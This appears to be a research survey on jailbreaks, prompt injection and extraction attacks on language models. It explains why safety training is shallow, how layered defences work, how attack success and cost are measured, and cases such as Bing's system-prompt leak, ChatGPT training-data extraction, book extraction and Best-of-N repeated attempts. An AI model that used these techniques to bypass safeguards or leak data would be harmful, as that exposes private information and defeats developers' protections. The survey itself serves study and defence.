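# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction in language models, and how much effort they take

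## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction: what they are and why they work

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction are attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker who chooses some of the text a model reads can sometimes make it answer a question it should refuse, follow a stranger's instructions or repeat text it should keep private. This requires no stolen password or flaw in the computer that runs the model. Defences have improved a lot since the first systematic studies in 2023. For most current models, the practical question is how much working time, computing power or money an attack takes, and how many calls to the model.

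### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these steps. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model that will continue almost any text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to refuse requests they consider harmful. Training it to refuse is called safety training or safety alignment.

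A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, such as to stay polite and talk only about train tickets. Users rarely see it. The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web page or file it has opened as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each source's text begins, and the model is trained to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a web page.

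Other software separates commands from data more firmly. A well-built database program receives the two separately and will not run data as a command, whatever the data contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, the equivalent flaw in databases. His argument is based on how models work and is not a proof, and he expects defences to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

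In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model relies on the markers to identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five kinds of marker and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, a probe could learn only what the marker itself changed. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the markers in place and at 83% after the researchers deleted every marker. When the marker and the style of the text disagreed, the probe results followed the style. The model was identifying the speaker mostly by style, which an outsider can control. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion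 to 70% where they found the most.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the limits that the developer has put on the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks in a draft framework of July 2026 as unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Suppose a school runs an AI homework tutor that must never write a pupil's essay, and a pupil finds a way to make it write one on volcanoes. The jailbreak is universal if the same trick works for nearly every subject, and narrow if it works for little besides volcanoes. This breadth matters a good deal when people rate how serious a jailbreak is.

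Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize the definition in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The attacker takes a request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse and rewrites it as $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the answer $M(P_j)$ fulfils $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge has to compare the answer with the original request because the rewritten version may no longer resemble it.

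Prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In the indirect form, the victim is usually the user, and the attacker never talks to the model. For example, a librarian asks an assistant to summarise readers' reviews of a cookbook. One reviewer has included a sentence addressed to AI assistants, and the summary recommends that reviewer's own cookbook. An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent that can send emails or spend money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's newest models, also covers a direct form, in which users try to override the developer's instructions. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and a single message can do both.

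The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its later account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Willison chose the name because the flaw resembles SQL injection, an older database attack in which a program treats data as a command.

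Extraction is an attempt to get a model to output its hidden instructions or passages it memorised in training. For example, a customer might get a garden centre's chatbot to recite next week's discounts from its system prompt. Willison showed an injected instruction that made GPT-3 print its own prompt, so extraction can be the purpose of an injection. Developers disagree about how much leaked instructions matter. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, but the garden centre would presumably want to keep its discounts secret until they start.

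### Why safety training leaves gaps

Most later work starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is *competing objectives*. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors rewards good answers, but it also penalises drift from the base model and includes a term for predicting ordinary text, so there is some trade-off between safety and the base model's behaviour from the start.

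The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model learns rare languages, odd formats and computer encodings in pretraining, and it can follow a harmful request written in one of them because it wasn't trained to refuse there.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, most of them designed around the two causes, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, and later 317 more that they had not seen when designing the attacks. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the 32 requests and Claude with none. Simple methods each worked on a fraction of them, and the best combinations worked on 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For each of the 32, at least one method worked. On the larger set, the three strongest methods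 together succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Wei and colleagues call this last measure "adaptive", but they fixed the attacks in advance and counted a success if any of them worked. They also counted every on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was correct, so the figures measure how often refusal failed better than how much harm would have followed.

Two of their findings bear on whether training can close the gap. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained against that type, but other attacks still worked on it. The bigger GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in one respect, because its extra capability gave safety training more to cover. It could read requests in a certain standard encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand, and it answered 34% of them.

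Both causes describe what goes wrong but not where in the model it happens. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because GPT-4 and Claude were closed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They noticed that each model's refusals usually began the same way. Across 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and a version of Gemma used a single phrase in 96.7%.

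So they took the base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, and began each of the models' replies with a stock refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma one, which made them look nearly as safe as models with safety training.

They then compared the trained and base models token by token, along harmful answers written beforehand. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which at position $k$ is

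$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ the answer up to that point and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero where the two models give identical probabilities. Qi and colleagues found it high over the first few tokens and much lower after them. Safety training had changed how the model began a reply and had left the rest close to the base model. When a reply already had a harmful opening, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. This gives competing objectives a location. The opening tokens settle whether the model refuses, and from there on the old habit of plausible continuation takes over.

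Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training stops at the opening of a reply because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers do not write ones that start out helpful and turn into a refusal halfway. In reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for replies it has produced itself, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches a situation in which a deeper safeguard would earn a reward.

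In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason, a mathematical one, why learning favours the first tokens of a refusal. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. After a few words of apology, even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal well, so it has little left to learn there. Lyu and colleagues prove that if $p$ exceeds $1-\epsilon$ at all later positions, the gradient of the model's predictions there stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at the start of training, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to a change in the parameters. Their measurements on two Llama models support this only loosely. The probabilities rise sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which Lyu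 and colleagues defend as high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 a good deal of gradient remains. The proof doesn't establish how strongly learning favours the first tokens.

Work since 2025 mostly confirms that safety alignment is shallow and looks for remedies. *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still treats shallow alignment as an established property of current models, and proposes replacing the fragile opening of an answer with a short written assessment that ends in an explicit decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages extended the effect of alignment further into the answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression of unsafe text was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state distinguishes a harmful answer more and more clearly as the answer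 grows, even while the model goes on writing it. Training has failed to connect this signal to a refusal. Safety behaviour is also concentrated inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced it in Llama models to 50 attention heads (small components that relate tokens to one another), and over 90% of its causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, seem to be vulnerable too, even though they have time to reconsider. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models by training a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one request that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95% of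 the time, depending on the model. A control that used only the first word did little better than chance.

Ri and colleagues also cut the thinking off at a fifth of its length and had the model finish several times from the same point. They measured how much the endings disagreed with $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the endings agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2, roughly what a split of 95 to 5 would give. Turning the thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it did not reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals for any model. They say an early decision is not a fault in itself, because many requests are clearly fine or clearly not. The largest of the four models had about 20 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the biggest commercial systems, whose internals outsiders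 cannot probe.

There is some evidence that those systems have since improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, an attacking model that had played no part in training generated half the prompts, and refusal rates stayed high. This directly tests for mismatched generalisation, and the result is better than the 2023 experiments would have suggested, but it does not settle why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two-cause account by asking which kinds of language each stage of training covers, but still calls the account a hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood.

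### The layers around a deployed model

Refusal training does not stop every attack, so developers add other safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. Developers apply safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm.

A request to a large commercial model may pass through most of these safeguards. The company first decides who gets access. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at launch. A classifier, a separate model that looks for harmful content, can screen the request before the main model sees it. The system prompt may contain safety instructions, and the main model may refuse. While the model writes, other software can monitor its internal activations and stop it, and another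 classifier can check the finished answer. Later, offline monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, and the company can close accounts or, as OpenAI does for users it considers risky, make the model refuse more often.

These layers are separate enough that a company can sell one model with different sets of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two configurations of a single model. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

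More layers also mean more false alarms. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology question, a less capable model takes over, and many of the flagged questions were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85%. A classifier can also be too weak to catch some requests. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter has to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards, since it will miss requests written in an encoding it cannot decode.

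Nearly all of these defenses can be removed from an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can run it without classifiers, monitoring or accounts. Refusal training remains, but it is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat very briefly on further examples, all harmful, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Jailbreak test results depend on which layers of protection were switched on. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the bare model and warns that they measure only one layer, so a jailbreak that works in those tests may not work against the product.

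### Success rates and the cost of an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 17 attacks on nine models, defines this as $n/m$, the number of successes divided by the total number of queries. The rate per attempt and the rate per request can differ enormously for the same attack, because an attacker may try a request many times and needs to succeed only once. Chu and colleagues allowed most methods one response per candidate prompt, but for one method they collected 50 responses to each question and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

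OpenAI reports both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results for GPT-6 Astra. In the company's own tests of indirect injection, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. On a set of 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The two results use different attacks as well as different counting methods, so neither can be used to correct the other.

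A success rate also needs a baseline. Llama 3 answered 39% of the forbidden questions in the test by Chu and colleagues with no attack at all, so an attack that scores 50% there has added only 11 percentage points. The rate also depends on the judge, because one that accepts any on-topic reply will report more successes than one that checks whether the reply is useful. Xu and colleagues add that the rate doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run or on another model.

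No success rate includes what the attacker spent. Researchers count that in four units.

Expert hours are the natural unit for measuring effort when people do the work, but they don't account for the expert's skill or prior learning. They also don't separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find may take the next person minutes to use once it is public. In its draft framework, Anthropic separately rates how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

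Queries, meaning calls to the model under attack, are easy to count and suit automated attacks as a measure of effort. But a query can be one line or a book-length conversation, and the count leaves out other work, such as calls to a second model that writes or grades the attempts. Chu and colleagues found that a "step" means different things in different published attacks, such as a round of optimisation in one and a call to the target in another. A query count also does not show whether the developer would have noticed the attack and closed the account partway through.

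Automated attacks of different designs can be compared by counting the computing operations they use. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations to read a thousand tokens. An attacker who has the weights can estimate the total for a whole search this way, but outsiders have to guess the parameter count of a closed model. The count also leaves out the work of the people who designed the search.

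All of these, including wages, can be counted in money, which makes it the easiest figure to compare with what an attacker might gain. But prices change, so an old estimate can mislead even if the attack still works the same way. A total in dollars also doesn't show what the money bought. Anyone with a credit card can buy a thousand dollars of computing time, but a criminal may not be able to buy a thousand dollars of work from one of the few people who can break a well-defended model.

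## Recovering hidden instructions and training text from chatbots

Extracting a system prompt can take almost no effort. Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, on a Tuesday in February 2023. By Wednesday, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu had got it to print its hidden instructions, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Whoever wrote the instructions had expected people to try this, since lines that Willison (2023) published that week told the chatbot not to disclose its internal name, Sydney, and to refuse requests for its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

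Some people wondered whether the list was genuine, because chatbots can make up plausible text. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023) reports that a second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the instructions in a different way. By Friday the chatbot had stopped giving them out. Liu thought Microsoft had probably changed little and suspected the change could still be bypassed.

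Later that year Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often such attacks work. Across 11 models and three sources of prompts, simple text-based attacks recovered the prompt with high probability. Their method also distinguishes real prompts from invented ones with high precision. This helps with commercial products, where outsiders can't check an extracted prompt against the original.

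Training a model to refuse such requests doesn't fully protect the prompt, because the model's ordinary answers also carry information about it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), researchers trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from normal replies, without adversarial queries. Its reconstructions still scored above 92 out of 100 for similarity to the original when the replies came from models it had not been trained on. The score measures resemblance, not exact wording, but a reconstruction that close is enough to clone an app whose main asset is its prompt. *Just Ask* (2026), which used coding agents to extract prompts from frontier models, concludes that current technology cannot keep a prompt secret.

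That matters little to Anthropic, which publishes its system prompts and does not regard their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. A business that builds on someone else's model can take the same view and keep anything sensitive out of the prompt. The garden centre, for example, could leave its discounts out of the prompt until the day they start.

### Training text from ChatGPT

A system prompt is part of the model's input every time it runs, whereas the model processed its training text months or years earlier and retains only what is stored in its parameters. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have trouble telling a memorised passage from fluent text the model made up.

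In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this checking problem at scale. They call a training passage *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training set can write a prompt that makes the model output it word for word. A passage is *discoverably memorised* if the model completes it when given the words that came before it in training. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorise about 1% of their training data. But the best-known real attack, on OpenAI's GPT-2, had verifiably recovered only about 600 passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the data. The attackers had checked the model's output by hand, using Google searches.

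Nasr and colleagues suspected that the earlier attack had extracted much more training text than anyone could confirm. They ran it on nine models whose training data are public, generated a billion tokens from each and searched the training data automatically for matches. They found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model. Earlier counts had been lower mostly because of how matches were checked.

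The researchers counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. To choose that length, they looked for overlaps between the training datasets and news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that to be safe.

OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the model's output with nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, that they combined from four public datasets. When 50 tokens in a row match this collection, memorisation is by far the likeliest explanation. In their first tests, they found that only 0.02% of 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, belonged to memorised sequences, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Chat training seemed to have stopped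 the model from reproducing its training data.

The researchers then found an unusual request that made the model stop responding like a chatbot. Some of the text that followed was copied from its training data, and the model produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it normally did. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, pieces of code, entire poems and personal details of dozens of people. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised items such as phone numbers and email addresses.

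The $200 covers only the queries. It leaves out the researchers' time and the three weeks a 176-core machine spent building the index and running the searches for the whole study.

The automatic check also missed many matches. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for text from 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them online, but only 70 of those were in the nine-terabyte collection. The true yield was therefore probably about twice what they reported.

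Another of their experiments tested whether chat training had removed the memorised text or only hidden it. They took the 1,000 longest passages recovered from ChatGPT and gave the model each one without its last 50 tokens. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, though it had already produced every passage in full. The sibling model did so in 75%. Chat training had left the text in place but mostly stopped the model from continuing it on request. This fits a later finding by Qi and colleagues that training models to refuse changed the start of a reply far more than the rest.

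It also means a company could run the standard memorisation tests on its finished chatbot and wrongly conclude that it was safe. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, therefore recommends testing the base model and the complete product as well as the trained chat model.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report in *Bye Bye Bye*, a post for the file-storage company Dropbox, that OpenAI had an incomplete filter in place by November and widened it on 29 January 2024, after Dropbox pointed out the gaps. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had also begun to flag the request as a violation of its terms.

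These measures dealt with one attack. In their post, the researchers distinguish an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter can block the unusual request, but the text is still in the model's parameters, and another attack may extract it. The original request had not worked on any other commercial model they tried. But *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, describes a second attack that also undoes a model's chat training.

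### Estimating the text nobody has seen yet

Nasr and colleagues extracted ten thousand passages on a small budget. To find out how much an attacker with more money could extract, they had to estimate how many memorised passages had not yet appeared.

Estimates of how much text a model has memorised can start from a method for counting fish. A biologist marks $N$ fish, puts them back, later catches $K$ fish and finds that $L$ of them are marked. She estimates that the lake holds $NK/L$ fish. If she marks 100 fish, and 10 of the next 50 she catches are marked, the estimate is 500. The method works if every fish is equally easy to catch, but some memorised passages are much easier to extract than others. A model may produce a common software licence often and a stranger's address once in a billion tokens. The common passages turn up in both samples of the model's output, which makes $L$ too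 large and the estimate too small.

Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does not need that assumption. Suppose someone has collected 1,000 memorised strings from a model, counting repeats, and 200 of them are strings seen exactly once. The chance that the next one is new is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. In general, with $n$ draws and $n_1$ strings seen exactly once,

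$$P(\text{next draw is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}.$$

To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 draws at random and pretend it came last. It would have been new only if its string appeared nowhere among the other 999. That is true of the 200 strings seen once, so the chance is 20%. The real next draw is in almost the same position, but it follows 1,000 draws instead of 999.

In the ChatGPT experiment, over 93% of the memorised strings appeared once and about 4% appeared twice. The formula converts those proportions into a chance of roughly 80% or more that the next memorised string would be new, so continuing the attack would have recovered many more.

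Estimating beyond the next draw requires a simulation. The computer draws an imaginary string according to the Good-Turing probabilities, updates the counts as if it were real, and repeats this many times. For ChatGPT, this gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues advise against relying on this number because the same method gave far too low an estimate for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model from which they could generate much more text. Using the first billion tokens, the simulation predicted about 3.6 million sequences, but they had found over 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. The estimate stabilised only after about 500 million memorised examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

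Instead, they offer a rougher guess, which assumes that ChatGPT's yield would grow with further queries as GPT-Neo's did, although the two models are quite different. On that assumption, ChatGPT would have memorised hundreds of millions of these sequences, about a gigabyte of text. (The sequences overlap, so one long passage contains many of them.) The lower bound of 1.5 million is statistically sounder, but it is probably far below the true number.

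Good-Turing predicts the next draw well but becomes less accurate further ahead. If some strings each have a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, a thousand draws would most likely include none of them, whether there are a dozen such strings or a hundred thousand, so the sample provides very little information about them. The method also fails if the source of the draws changes. Nobody could have used the output of the ordinary attack, which produced almost nothing, to predict what the unusual request would extract. Both limits also apply to estimates of how many undiscovered attacks a model has.

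### Whole books from later models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract particular books, whereas the ChatGPT study recovered whatever the model happened to produce. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening.

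Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 went along with this without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so Ahmed and colleagues used a known jailbreak that relies on many repeated attempts. They then measured how much of the book each model had reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly word-for-word passages with at least 100 matching words. That minimum is much stricter than the one in the ChatGPT study, which was about 37 words. The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with one run per model.

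| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Cost | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 | 821 words |

The costs exclude the search for a jailbreak, which was cheap, and the experiments used to choose settings for each model. Because Ahmed and colleagues tuned each model's settings separately, they warn against using the results to rank the models. GPT-4.1's result was only 4% partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. They recovered more when they started again at each later chapter.

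*Harry Potter* was also an unusually good case for extraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of each of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the runs on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Spending more did not necessarily recover more text. A run on *Frankenstein* with Grok 3 cost $77.12, and the longest passage it recovered was 275 words.

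As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None could continue even its opening, so it is unlikely that the models reproduced the older books by guessing. But a book's presence in the training data does not guarantee that anyone can extract it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a similar attempt to extract the novel *Sandman Slim* from Meta's Llama, which had been trained on it. The model produced plausible new text instead of the novel's.

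Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025. The procedure still worked on some of the systems 90 days later, in December. These models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

Extracting a novel for $120 costs more than buying it from a bookshop, so few people would have reason to do it just to get the book. This is no reassurance to the people whose phone numbers were extracted from ChatGPT, because their details were not for sale anywhere.

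A later study reports higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further training on one set of books and then tested them on others, 81 in all. When given plot summaries, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of a book, with single word-for-word passages of over 460 words. The long passages are strong evidence of memorisation, but the percentages are weaker evidence because they count any match of five words or more, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt.

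In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the percentages are invalid. He co-wrote both the ChatGPT study and the one by Ahmed and colleagues, and he published his objections after people considering copyright lawsuits asked him about the new results. Five words can match by chance. A capable model could also rebuild short phrases from the names and details in the summaries, which were about half as long as the excerpts and kept the original order of events. Cooper notes that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20 and 51% even though none had a matching passage of more than 20 words. He says Liu and colleagues should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

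Liu and colleagues do report comparisons with unrelated books, which put chance overlap well below their results. They also found almost no correlation between how much a summary shared with its excerpt and the length of the longest match. That supports counting the long passages as recovered text, which Cooper accepts, but it doesn't test the short matches, which make up most of the total. In the tests on authors outside the training set, matches of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the text counted as recovered, and passages of 50 words or more for only 5.6%. Counting only those longer passages, the models reproduced about 3% of a typical book, but GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline*.

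Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. For most of the books, this recovered only scattered fragments. An attacker would also need to have a copy of the book already, to write the summaries and identify the matching pieces in the output.

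## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may get an answer on a later try. The jailbreak that recovered *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on repeated tries. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of this approach in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Best-of-N sends the same harmful request up to $N$ times, each time with random changes to the surface of the text that keep it readable, and stops at the first harmful answer. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't adjust the attack in response to refusals.

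### Ten thousand tries in 2024, and twenty in 2026

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 tries for each. Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was asked once, unchanged, Claude complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini with none. A hundred tries were enough for 41% of the requests with Claude and for half of them with GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The attack also worked on spoken requests and on requests shown as pictures, although it succeeded less often with pictures than with text on the same model.

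A software judge flagged the harmful answers, and the researchers then read every flagged answer. They counted an answer if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

Over 500 tries, the random changes raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times the rate from resending the request unchanged. But the researchers found no pattern in which changes worked. When they took prompts that had succeeded and sent each one again 100 times, the text prompts produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. The attack succeeds mostly by chance, so a prompt that worked once is unreliable for anyone who wants to reuse it.

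Newer models resist Best-of-N better, at least over short runs. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave the attack 20 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% with GPT-5 and 2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On two open-weight models from OpenAI, it reached 33% and 36% under the same conditions. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the requests and the judge differ. But in a separate test with 100 tries on GPT-4o, the attack reached 54.5%, close to the original result, which suggests that this version is about as strong as the first. Twenty tries are too few to show how often the attack would succeed on these newer models with 10,000.

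*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested a related kind of attack on more recent models. The study put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, each in six fixed disguises, and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Six tries therefore broke at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, even if every success was on a different request. Attacks that revised the request after each refusal did better.

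### The curve for a single request

Suppose that a request has the same chance $p$ of succeeding on every try, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$S(N) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If the chance $p$ that a single try succeeds is 0.001, a safety test that tries the request once will almost certainly record a refusal. The chance of at least one success is 1% after ten tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 4,600. Each extra try multiplies the chance of no success by 0.999, so that chance falls exponentially.

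In tests, success rates usually rise much more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on a single attempt. If that chance stayed fixed, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

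The successor model shows an even wider gap. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface with safeguards off, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough to reach 99%. The 17.8% average evidently mixes cases where the injection works almost at once with cases where it fails for hundreds of attempts. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

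### Why the average rises so slowly

The same thing happens with jailbreaks, because requests differ enormously in how hard they are. Imagine a test with equal numbers of three kinds of request, which succeed on one try in 10, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The formula gives these success rates:

| Tries | One in 10 | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
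| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

Each column rises steeply, but at a different number of tries, so the average gains only 15 to 18 points for every tenfold increase. When the easy requests have all succeeded, the hard ones have barely begun to succeed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in the records of the 2024 experiment. For each request taken alone, failure died away exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over the 159 requests followed a power law instead, which means that multiplying the number of tries by ten always divided the quantity on the graph by the same amount. Hughes and colleagues had already fitted such a law to their results,

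$$-\log S(N) = A N^{-s},$$

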